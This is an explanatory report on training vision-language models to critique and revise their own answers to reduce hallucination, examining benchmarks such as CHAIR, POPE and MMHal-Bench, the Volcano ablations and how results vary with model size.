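# Self-critique and rewriting to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, and the effect of backbone size

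## What hallucination in vision-language models is and how it is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or a request, and answers in text. Its answers are fluent, but some include content that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. One proposed remedy is to train the model to critique its own answer, revise it, and keep whichever version it rates higher. Researchers have reported fewer hallucinations with this procedure. Whether the procedure caused the reduction depends partly on which model they started from and partly on how they counted the errors.

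### The three parts of a model, and what "7B" counts

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) divides the typical vision-language model into three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors. It is often adapted from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The connector, which can be as simple as a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then writes the answer from the converted vectors and the user's text.

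Labels such as 7B and 13B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The count usually covers only the language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, comes in 7B and 13B versions, both with the same 0.4-billion-parameter image encoder, the part that processes the picture, according to *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). CogVLM, another 7B model listed there, has a 4.7-billion-parameter image encoder, so the encoders of two 7B models can differ in size more than tenfold. The label also doesn't indicate image resolution. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave their 7B model images of 256 × 256 pixels and their 13B model images of 336 × 336, so any comparison of the two model sizes also compares two resolutions.

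Papers also use the word "backbone" for two different things. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses "language backbone" for the language model alone, while *Volcano* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a self-critiquing model of that name, uses "backbone" for the whole of LLaVA-1.5. This report uses "backbone" for the language model inside a vision-language model, and "starting model" for the whole vision-language model, including the image encoder, before self-critique training. LLaVA-1.5 7B and the 7B model of Sun and colleagues have the same backbone, a language model called Vicuna-v1.5, but they are different starting models, with different training data and image resolutions.

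### Kinds of error and where they come from

Liu and colleagues illustrate three types of error with an image of a man, a bicycle and some cups. The model's description invents two objects, a laptop and a small dog. It also gets an attribute wrong by giving the man long hair (a wrong colour would be the same type of error), and a relation wrong by putting the bicycle in front of him. Several benchmarks count only invented objects, so a model can do well on them while still getting attributes and relations wrong.

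There is less agreement on how to score expressions of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers on text-only language models and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident error. The rest did not make that distinction, so they could count "I am not sure" the same way as a confident false statement.

The two main explanations for hallucination are that the image encoder fails to pass on enough detail and that the language model fills in what usually occurs together, whatever the picture shows. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to tell these apart by comparing a captioning model's mistakes with the predictions of two reference models. One was trained to predict objects from the image alone, and the other to predict the next word from the preceding words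 alone. For example, one caption described a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork in the image. The word-only model's first prediction was "fork", while the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Across the captioning models tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that matched the word-only model's predictions, and those that hallucinated less made mistakes that matched the image-only model's.

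Those were small captioning models, but the pattern also appeared in models built on large language models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. In four models, roughly half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most common types, compared with the one in eight expected if errors were spread evenly. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

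The evidence for weak image features comes from changing the image input while keeping the language model the same. Zhai and colleagues raised the input resolution of a LLaVA model from 112 to 336 pixels, and the share of detailed captions with at least one invented object fell from 79% to 64%, at about the same caption length. They used only 100 images, so the difference is 15 captions. They also suggest that the two causes are connected, because training captions often name objects too small or too hidden for the encoder to detect. The language model then learns to associate those objects with other words in the caption, and later adds them when those words appear.

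In self-critique, a model normally checks its answer using the same image encoder. A second pass could remove the fork if the image features contradict it, but it cannot restore detail that the encoder lost the first time.

### Counting objects: CHAIR

The main measures date from 2018 to 2023 and are still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) evaluates on POPE, and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports CHAIR, POPE and AMBER.

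CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, is the oldest. A script extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto the 80 MSCOCO types ("player" becomes "person"), and compares the result with the objects that human annotators recorded. There are two versions, one per caption (s, for sentence) and one per object (i, for instance):

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

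$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model's caption describes her as talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR_i is 1/3 and CHAIR_s is 1. Another model's caption mentions only the woman and the phone, and scores 0 on both. Together, the two captions have a CHAIR_s of 1/2 and a CHAIR_i of 1/5.

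### Asking about objects: POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable alternative. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. They used 500 images with six questions each, and chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common types in the collection (popular), or from the types that most often occur alongside the objects in the picture (adversarial). The adversarial set directly tests whether a model reports an absent object because it often appears with those present, and models generally do worst on it.

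Papers usually report accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of about 67%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. One of the models that Li and colleagues tested did this on the popular and adversarial sets, and others came close, so it helps to report the share of "yes" answers alongside F1.

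In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested hallucination benchmarks, including POPE. POPE's scores agreed closely with human judgement of the same answers (a correlation of 0.96). But when the researchers negated the questions, so that the correct answers flipped, the accuracy of one model, Qwen-VL-7B, dropped from 79% to 50%. They also judged 16% of the POPE items they sampled to be invalid, mainly because of errors in the original image labels.

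Studies also disagree on whether yes/no answers predict what a model will write in a description. Li and colleagues found that they do, as none of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP had answered "no" appeared in its captions. Zhai and colleagues found the opposite. Of the four models they tested, Shikra did best on POPE, yet 83% of its detailed captions contained invented objects, the highest share of the four. Caption length may explain the conflict. InstructBLIP's captions in the first study averaged about eight words, which leaves little room for contradiction, whereas Zhai and colleagues looked at captions of around 100 words.

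### Grading by a language model: MMHal-Bench and GAVIE

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the picture. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, grades each answer. It does so from text alone: it receives the question, a list of the image's contents, a human-written answer and the model's answer. The grades run up to 6. An answer that is free of hallucination but uninformative gets a 3, and anything below 3 counts as hallucination, so a paper can report both an average score and a hallucination rate. (Lee and colleagues describe the scale as 0 to 5, although the original grading instructions go to 6.)

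The benchmark has 96 questions, so one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and small differences between models mean very little. Sun and colleagues also designed the questions so that the 13B version of the first LLaVA would fail, so its higher hallucination rate (84%, compared with 76% for the 7B version) doesn't show that larger models hallucinate more.

GAVIE, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), also relies on GPT-4 and a text version of the image, made up of captions and object positions. It prompts GPT-4 to act as a teacher and give each answer two scores from 0 to 10, one for accuracy and one for relevancy, meaning how directly the answer follows the instruction. Only the accuracy score measures hallucination, so an average of the two can rise without any drop in errors.

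Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Agreement on the finer grades is weaker. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Yan and colleagues measured correlations with human evaluation of 0.75 for MMHal-Bench and 0.79 for GAVIE, both well below the correlation for POPE. However, the two benchmarks cover a broader range of errors and can detect a wrong colour or a misplaced bicycle in free text.

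### Descriptions and questions together: AMBER

Wang and colleagues built AMBER to do without a language model as judge. Annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, plus absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine there. The model receives the request "Describe this image." and a script extracts the objects from its answer. If R is the set of objects in the answer, A the annotated objects and H the likely imaginary ones, then for each answer:

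$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

A fourth metric, Hal, is the share of answers with a CHAIR above zero. AMBER computes CHAIR for each answer and then averages the results, while the original CHAIR_i pools the objects from all answers first, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. The two scores are therefore not comparable, although both are called CHAIR. For the two captions of the woman on the phone, pooling gives 0.20 and averaging gives 0.17.

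AMBER also has about 14,000 yes/no questions, which cover attributes and relations as well as objects. Qwen-VL reached an F1 of 91.0 on objects but 61.6 on relations, so a test of objects alone can miss a large weakness.

### Why short answers score well

A caption that mentions fewer things has fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose every object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A caption with three objects will contain an invention about 14% of the time, and a caption with ten objects about 40% of the time, even though the model's error rate per object is the same. Real descriptions are probably worse, because Wang and colleagues found that invented objects appear mostly in the middle and later parts of an answer.

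Caption length can dominate CHAIR scores. Zhai and colleagues measured a CHAIR_s of 1.4% for InstructBLIP when its captions averaged 2.3 words, but 72% in their own test of detailed captions, which averaged 108 words. Yan and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." One version of InstructBLIP went from 81 words per answer to 11, and its CHAIR fell from 8.5% to 3.1%, although the model was the same.

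A hallucination score should therefore be reported with a coverage score. If annotators had listed five objects in the photograph of the woman on the phone, the caption "a woman" would have a perfect CHAIR and a Cover of 0.2. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall, which is the same quantity as Cover, for this reason. *PruneHal* (2025) reports AMBER's CHAIR, Hal and Cog but not Cover, so its AMBER results cannot show whether the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects present. Coverage can also change how models rank. In the AMBER results, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) had at least one hallucination in 30.7% of its answers, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, but it covered 67% of the objects, against 49%, and a smaller share of the objects it mentioned were invented.

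Self-critique is especially prone to this problem, since the easiest revision is to delete whatever looks doubtful. MMHal-Bench has no coverage metric, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it. The average score gives some protection, because an uninformative answer with no hallucination gets only a 3, but the hallucination rate doesn't penalize such answers at all.

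### Two causes at once

Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together, so their effects can't be separated. Suppose a gardener switches to a new fertiliser and moves the tomatoes to a sunnier bed in the same spring, and the harvest doubles. The gardener can't tell how much the fertiliser contributed, because the tomatoes also got more sun. Planting both beds and using the new fertiliser on half of each would have avoided the problem.

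Comparisons of hallucination between vision-language models can mix the effect of self-critique with that of the starting model. Lee and colleagues trained Volcano, a self-critiquing model, from LLaVA-1.5. They compared it with several methods, including LURE, a correction method built around an older model, MiniGPT-4. Because the two differ in both correction method and starting model, the comparison can't show how much of any difference in hallucination is due to Volcano's self-critique. A matched comparison would apply both methods to the same starting model.

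## How a model is trained to critique, rewrite and choose

Self-critique started with models that handle only text. Later systems adapted Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model answers a request, writes feedback on its answer and rewrites the answer to fit the feedback, for several rounds if necessary. The same model does all three jobs with different prompts, so the method needs no training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the idea back to Constitutional AI, in which a model checked its outputs against written principles. The survey also identifies circularity as the main weakness. If an error comes from missing knowledge, the model's own feedback can't supply it.

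Prompting alone may achieve little. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed experiments on self-correction and found no convincing success with prompting in general tasks. Some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Others, including Self-Refine, began with needlessly weak first answers. For some tasks, Self-Refine's first-answer prompts contained wrong instructions or mislabelled examples, while its revision prompts were correct, so a revision could raise the score just by fixing errors the first prompts had caused. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as writing a sentence that includes five given words. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models can learn to correct themselves through fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), but many of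 the methods they list needed more than 100,000 examples.

In *SelFee*, Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) used a stronger model, ChatGPT, to write the training examples. ChatGPT answered an instruction, gave feedback on its answer and judged whether the answer needed revising. If so, it revised the answer and gave feedback again, until it judged that no more changes were needed. For questions with known solutions, such as those in mathematics and coding, they gave ChatGPT the solution when it wrote the feedback. They then trained LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, on 178,000 examples to write an answer, a critique and a revision in a single output.

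GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 questions relative to ChatGPT's. A 7B SelFee model that had to revise its answers at least three times scored 101.4, while a 13B model without this requirement scored 98.2. Ye and colleagues suggested that extra computation while answering may be more effective than a larger model. However, the 13B model also did best with at least three revisions, so the comparison favored the 7B model. Ye and colleagues called their evaluation limited and unreliable, and asked readers to treat the claims with caution.

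SelFee has no step for comparing a revision with the answer it replaces, so it can replace a good answer with a worse one. When Ye and colleagues made ChatGPT revise answers that it had judged good enough, the answers got worse.

In November 2023, Lee and colleagues released Volcano, which applied the method to images and added a decision step. They describe it as the first vision-language model, to their knowledge, to improve through repeated feedback on its own answers. Two of the four authors had worked on SelFee. *DRESS* (2024) describes a related model that learned to refine its first answers from written feedback over several turns of conversation.

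### Volcano's loop, line by line

A single model, M, carries out every step. It receives an image I and a question Q, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question, $R_{\text{initial}} = M(I, Q)$. This answer becomes the current best, $R_{\text{best}}$.
2. The model writes a critique of the current best answer, $F = M(I, Q, R_{\text{best}})$.
3. The model writes a revision that takes the critique into account, $R_{\text{revised}} = M(I, Q, R_{\text{best}}, F)$.
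4. The model chooses between the two versions, $R_{\text{decided}} = M(I, Q, R_{\text{best}}, R_{\text{revised}})$. It sees them as options A and B, in random order, and replies with a letter.
5. If the model picks the current best, the loop stops and that answer is final. If it picks the revision, the revision becomes the current best and the model goes back to step 2, for at most three rounds.

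Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a question from MMHal-Bench about the colour of a silver pot with red berries in it. Volcano first answers that the pot is red. Its critique gives the colour as silver, so the model revises its answer to match and then chooses the revision in the decision step. The corrected answer goes into the next round as the current best.

The model receives the image at every step. When it chooses, it also receives the question and the two answers but not the critique, so it has to compare the answers with the image and can't simply follow its own criticism. Lee and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers because language models that act as judges can favour an option because of its position.

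Volcano would gain very little by continuing after it rejects a revision. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same input gives the same output. Another round would produce the same critique and revision, and the result could change only if the options were in a different order.

The critique prompt calls for feedback on the answer, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A model that follows the prompt will tend to comment on correct answers too, and only the decision step protects against a rewrite that makes the answer worse.

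### Where the training examples come from

An ordinary vision-language model gets little training in criticising answers, so Lee and colleagues built a training set for this task. They took images, questions and reference answers from a dataset that Sun and colleagues had released, using only the first question in each conversation. LLaVA-SFT+ 7B, also from Sun and colleagues, answered the questions, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo then wrote the critiques.

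OpenAI's model could not process images, so Lee and colleagues gave it captions and, where the collection had them, details of the objects in the picture. They also gave it the question, the answer from LLaVA-SFT+ and the reference answer. They instructed it to explain why LLaVA-SFT+'s answer was imperfect and how to improve it, and to accept synonyms and paraphrases as correct. Where there were no object details, they used the caption alone rather than run an object detector, because the detector's mistakes would have ended up in the critiques.

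The training target for the revision step is the reference answer rather than a revision written by a model, and the input is the image, the question, the first answer and the critique. Suppose LLaVA-SFT+ had described a plate of broccoli and added a fork that wasn't there. The critique, based on the caption and object list, would identify the fork as an error. Volcano would learn to write that critique when given the picture and the faulty answer, and to produce the reference answer when given the critique as well.

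A critic that works from a caption and an object list can't confirm details missing from both. If an answer correctly mentioned a clock on the wall but neither source did, gpt-3.5-turbo could easily have called the clock a hallucination, and Volcano would have learned to criticise a true statement.

The critic was also given the reference answer. Lee and colleagues saw that it might base its criticism on that answer, which Volcano won't have for new questions, so they instructed it to rely on the image details instead. They don't report how well that worked. The revision step has a similar problem. Volcano is trained to revise using critiques from a model that was given the reference answer, and following those critiques leads to that answer. It isn't trained to ignore wrong critiques, although the ones it writes itself in use may be wrong.

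The mistakes in the training set also come from a model other than Volcano. That model, LLaVA-SFT+ 7B, is weaker, with a hallucination rate of 0.67 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 0.55 for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Some evidence suggests that a model's own errors make better training material. *From Denoising to Refining* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained in two stages, one in general revision and one in correcting its own errors. Each stage helped by itself, but the second helped more. Unlike Volcano, that model generates text by diffusion, which fills in many words in parallel, so the result may not carry over.

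The published description of the training data covers critiques and revisions but not choices. Lee and colleagues based the decision prompt on the LLaVA-1.5 work and formatted it as an ordinary multiple-choice question. The model may therefore have learned to choose more from LLaVA-1.5's general training than from the new examples.

### How much is teaching by a stronger model

Much of what Volcano learned came from outside the model, although the term "self-critique" suggests that a model improves by its own efforts. Captions and object details provided facts about the images, reference answers provided the solutions, and gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the critiques. gpt-3.5-turbo was a stronger writer than a 7B language model, but it couldn't see the images, so its main advantage here was access to the reference answers.

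In their review, Kamoi and colleagues group Volcano with SelFee among systems that learned from a stronger model's feedback. They point out that such feedback substitutes for human annotation. Developers of a state-of-the-art model have no stronger model to learn from, so they would need people to write critiques on a large scale.

This training could have improved the model's first answers as well as its ability to critique and revise them, because training on more images with reference answers may make a model more accurate before it criticises anything. When Lee and colleagues stopped Volcano 7B after its first answer on MMHal-Bench, its hallucination rate was 0.52, compared with 0.55 for LLaVA-1.5 7B. This gain, if it is real, did not come from self-critique at the time of answering.

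It isn't clear which part of the data produced it. One could find out by training LLaVA-1.5 on the same questions and reference answers without any critiques, but Lee and colleagues report no such test. The 0.52 is still a fairer baseline for the loop. Kamoi and colleagues recommend that the model writing the first answers get as much training as the model correcting them. In Volcano the same model does both, so only the improvement from 0.52 onwards should count as the loop's effect.

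It is also unclear which model the training started from. Lee and colleagues say they trained LLaVA-1.5. But according to the model card, KAIST AI's *volcano-7b*, they trained Vicuna-7B v1.5, LLaVA-1.5's backbone, on LLaVA-1.5's own data with 274,000 critique and revision examples mixed in. Their published training script also loads Vicuna. If the card is right, LLaVA-1.5 is a good control, because it had nearly the same training without the new examples. If Volcano started from the finished LLaVA-1.5, it was trained on the original data twice, which could account for some of the improvement.

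### What each step contributes

Lee and colleagues tested the steps by leaving some out (an ablation), using the 7B model and MMHal-Bench. Each rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 96 answers.

| Version | Hallucination rate | Answers with hallucination (of 96) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.55 | 53 | 2.42 |
| Volcano, first answer only | 0.52 | 50 | 2.45 |
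| Volcano, revision without decision | 0.56 | 54 | 2.33 |
| Volcano, at most one round | 0.51 | 49 | 2.54 |
| Volcano, at most two rounds | 0.50 | 48 | 2.58 |
| Volcano, at most three rounds (full loop) | 0.49 | 47 | 2.60 |

The full loop produced six fewer hallucinated answers than LLaVA-1.5. Training reduced the number by three before any critique, and the loop reduced it by another three.

Rewriting by itself did harm. When the revision always replaced the first answer, the number of hallucinated answers rose from 50 to 54. If r is the number of answers that the revision repaired and b the number that it broke, then

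$$50 - r + b = 54, \quad \text{so} \quad b = r + 4.$$

The revisions made four more answers wrong than they corrected. One likely reason is that following the critique always led to the right answer in the training data.

The decision step more than offset this. Lee and colleagues seem to have run the version without it for a single round, so the natural comparison is with one round of the complete loop, which left 49 hallucinated answers. Choosing at random between the first answer and the revision would have left about 52. Volcano therefore chose better than chance, but one round left only one fewer hallucinated answer than not revising at all. The second and third rounds each removed one more.

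Lee and colleagues conclude that the model finds it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones than to produce the right answer on the first try. Kamoi and colleagues dispute this as a general rule because they found that it holds only for tasks that are unusually easy to check. The table supports the claim only weakly because it covers so few answers.

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. A simple check is the sign test, which compares how many answers improved with how many got worse. A net gain of six answers passes the usual 5% threshold only if six improved and none got worse. With seven better and one worse, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 7%. A net gain of three can't pass even if no answers got worse. POPE, with its 9,000 yes/no questions, would have given a much more precise breakdown, but Lee and colleagues report the ablation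 only for MMHal-Bench.

The gain was also uneven across types of question. MMHal-Bench has 12 questions of each of its eight types, and Lee and colleagues give the average grade for each type. Summed over all the questions, Volcano 7B gained 18 grade points over LLaVA-1.5 7B. It gained 14 points on questions about things that are not in the picture and lost 9 on counting questions. This is roughly what one would expect if a second look helps the model withdraw things it invented but not see more precisely. With only 12 questions per type, though, a few answers could reverse the pattern, and these figures combine the effects of training and the loop.

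The ablation omits an obvious test, removing the critique while keeping everything else. The model could revise its answer without writing down what was wrong and then choose between the versions, or it could choose between two independent answers. Lee and colleagues cite Volcano's better results than systems that revise without a critique as evidence that the critique matters, but those systems also had different starting models. The three extra corrected answers could come from the critique or just from having a second answer to choose from.

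Later work relies less on a model's own judgement. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the strongest systems for images now use an outside check, such as an object detector or retrieved information. Volcano has no such check and relies on the same image encoder at every step.

### Where the model looks while it critiques

Lee and colleagues attribute Volcano's improvement to critiques containing more visual detail than first answers. Reading the outputs, they noticed that first answers often named the right objects but got attributes or relations wrong, while critiques described the image more fully. They then looked for the same difference in the model's attention weights.

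When a language model writes a token, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token and image feature. Volcano's encoder divides the image into 576 squares, each with its own feature, so one can plot the weights as a heatmap over the image. Lee and colleagues plotted these heatmaps for the MMHal-Bench questions on which Volcano chose its revised answer and the revision was an improvement. On average, Volcano gave the image features more attention while writing the critique than while writing its first answer.

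The pot shows the same pattern. The model attended mostly to the outer edges of the image, where the rim of the pot is, while writing the first answer, but it attended to the whole image, including the silver pot and the red berries, while writing the critique. The words "silver" and "red" in the critique had high attention weights on the areas with those colours. Lee and colleagues infer that writing a critique gives the model a more complete view of the image.

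Part of the difference may come from how Lee and colleagues averaged the weights. For each image feature, they averaged the l highest token weights in each text, where l is the length of the shorter text. This includes every token of the shorter text but only the highest-weighted tokens of the longer one. Suppose a first answer has 10 tokens, a critique has 50, and the weights in both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average for the answer is about 0.5, while the average for the critique's top 10 tokens is about 0.9, although neither text attends more to the image. If critiques are longer than first answers, as fuller descriptions tend to be, this method gives them higher averages. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of averaging and kept the one that gave the clearest picture.

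Another limitation is that the analysis covers only successful corrections. If the model attends to the image just as strongly when a critique is wrong, attention doesn't explain why some critiques work.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, found that a model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. They measured attention in four vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B, on questions about text in images. The models attended to the area containing the answer about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, but they often lacked visual detail. On questions where the relevant text filled less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 got 39% right. This rose to 70% when it also received an enlarged crop of the area, which Volcano's critique step does not receive.

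Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same disconnect using images in which people had marked the relevant evidence. The models' later layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations can override what the image features contain. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles in an altered Audi logo but still answered that there were four, as in the real one. Directing a model's attention to the relevant part of an image doesn't always help. *InCue* (2026), which presents a method for doing this, reports failures where the model still treated fire hydrants as red.

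High weights don't always indicate relevance, either. Zhang and colleagues note that models may use some tokens to store information about the whole image, and these tokens get high weights whatever the question is. To correct for this, they divided the weights for each question by the weights for a generic request to describe the image. Lee and colleagues didn't make this correction, so some of the bright spots in their heatmaps may be unrelated to the pot.

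Attention may still matter. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that accuracy clearly dropped when attention to the relevant parts of the image was reduced and the rest of the model was left unchanged. A similar experiment could reduce Volcano's attention to the silver areas while it writes the critique. If Volcano then failed to correct the colour, that would be good evidence for Lee and colleagues' explanation. The heatmaps show only that high attention and a successful correction occurred together.

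### The cost of the loop

Volcano took an average of 5.8 seconds to answer a question about an image, compared with 2.7 seconds for LLaVA-1.5. It runs the model at least four times per question, for the first answer, the critique, the revision and the decision, and up to ten times if it uses all three rounds. The time only roughly doubles, probably because a decision is one letter long and many questions need only one round. Lee and colleagues list the slower speed as a drawback and set the three-round limit partly to reduce it. Training the 7B version took 15 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the 13B version took 30 hours.

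Kamoi and colleagues argue that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use about the same amount of computation, such as generating several answers and picking the best. LLaVA-1.5 could write two complete answers in the 5.8 seconds that Volcano needs. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether choosing between those two would have reduced hallucination as much as the loop did.

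## How well models find their own errors, and how this changes with size

A model that corrects its own answer has to find the error and then fix it. It may miss the error, or find it but replace it with another. Volcano's results show only the combined outcome of these two steps. Researchers who tested the steps separately found that most vision-language models fix errors far better when a person has pointed them out. Larger models usually write better critiques, but their answers don't always improve as a result.

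### Testing critique and correction separately

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,645 answers to questions about images from 18 existing datasets. Some questions test reasoning, such as maths and science problems, and others test perception, such as counting, reading a sign or, in questions from POPE, saying whether an object is present. Seven models wrote the answers, giving up to five sentences of reasoning before each final answer. Of the final answers, 502 were wrong and 1,143 were right, although 179 of the right ones came with faulty reasoning. Three annotators went through the faulty answers sentence by sentence and explained each error.

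Wu and colleagues then gave 24 models two tasks. In the critique task, a model sees the image, the question and the answer, marks each sentence and the final answer as right or wrong, and explains any error. The critique score combines three F1 scores, for the final answers, the sentences and the explanations, with "wrong" as the positive label. It is the cube root of their product, so a model that guesses the labels well but explains badly still scores low. In the correction task, the model receives the answer with a critique, written either by an annotator or by the model itself, and writes a new answer. The measure for this task is correction gain:

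$$\text{correction gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers fixed}}{\text{all wrong answers}} - \frac{\text{right answers spoiled}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Suppose a model fixes 100 of the 502 wrong answers (20%) and spoils 114 of the 1,143 right ones (10%). Its correction gain is 10 points, but it ends up with 14 fewer right answers than it started with. Because there are about 2.3 times as many right answers as wrong ones, a model breaks even only if the percentage of wrong answers it fixes is about 2.3 times the percentage of right answers it spoils. A model with a gain of 5.4 points therefore lost accuracy if it spoiled more than about 4% of the right answers.

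Wu and colleagues describe the setting with self-written critiques as self-improvement, but all the models worked on the same pool of answers, so most models were criticising answers that other models had written.

### Correction gain by size

The table gives the results for the families that Wu and colleagues tested on both tasks at more than one size, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | Critique score | Correction gain, human critique | Correction gain, self-written critique |
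|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 21.8 | 40.3 | −8.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 21.0 | 40.2 | −7.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 34B | 11.1 | 39.2 | −1.7 |
| InternVL2 8B | 23.3 | 52.7 | 5.4 |
| InternVL2 26B | 25.2 | 59.3 | 6.0 |
| InternVL2 40B | 28.5 | 47.6 | 9.9 |
| InternVL2 76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 20.0 | 19.3 | −11.4 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
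| Qwen2-VL 72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 7.5 | 22.4 | −9.1 |
| LLaVA-OV 72B | 35.3 | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| Molmo 7B | 13.4 | 49.1 | 1.8 |
| Molmo 72B | 35.6 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 11.4 | 34.8 | −11.7 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 36.4 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |

Every model in the table did far better with human critiques than with its own, and Wu and colleagues conclude that writing the critique is the bottleneck. But the human critiques make the task unusually easy because they identify which answers are wrong, and on a yes/no question that reveals the right answer.

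In the LLaVA-v1.6 family, self-written critiques did less damage as the models grew, but they didn't get better. The 34B model had about half the critique score of the 7B model and marked only 5.7% of its inputs as incorrect, although 31% of the final answers were wrong. Correction gain rose from −8.7 to −1.7, probably because the larger models changed fewer answers. A model that never changes an answer has a gain of zero. With human critiques, all three sizes scored about 40.

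InternVL2 gives the more convincing evidence that size helps, because its gains are positive and rise at each step. But with 502 wrong answers, sampling error alone could shift each gain by roughly four or five points either way. The difference between 5.4 and 6.0 is well within that error, and the whole rise from 8B to 76B is borderline evidence of a real increase.

LLaVA-Critic is LLaVA-OV with extra training in evaluating answers, so comparing the two models shows the effect of that training at two sizes. At 7B, the training raised the critique score from 7.5 to 20.0, but the correction gain stayed negative (−9.1 before, −11.4 after). At 72B, the correction gain rose from −10.2 to 15.4. This contrast is the strongest sign in VISCO that a larger model can benefit more from learning to critique. Part of the difference is in how well the models fix errors, because the 72B model also became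 much better at using human critiques, while the 7B model didn't. Volcano's training includes revisions as well as critiques, so a 7B model trained that way may do better than LLaVA-Critic 7B.

Qwen2-VL's 72B model had a much higher critique score than its 7B model but a lower correction gain, −2.1 compared with 5.5. The 72B model was also worse at correcting its answers when given human critiques, so its weakness was in fixing errors rather than finding them. LLaVA-OV's critique score rose almost fivefold between 7B and 72B, but correction made its answers worse at both sizes.

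### What the critique scores measure

Wu and colleagues report that useful critique ability typically appears at about 70B parameters, based on their finding that most smaller models did worse than random guessing at labelling answers and sentences. Random guessing is a poor baseline here, because it gets an F1 of 38% on the final answers, while a model that marked every answer as wrong would get 47%, for the same reason that a model that always answers "yes" does well on POPE. The six general-purpose open models above 70B scored between 38% and 49%. A model may therefore have a low F1 because it rarely marks anything as wrong, and a middling F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell good answers from bad.

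The effect of size is clearer in the explanations, which are harder to guess. Explanation F1 was higher for the largest version of each model than for the 7B or 8B version, rising from 8% to 26% for Qwen2-VL, from 2% to 22% for LLaVA-OV, and from 11% to 17% for InternVL2. GPT-4o reached 40% and a human annotator 71%.

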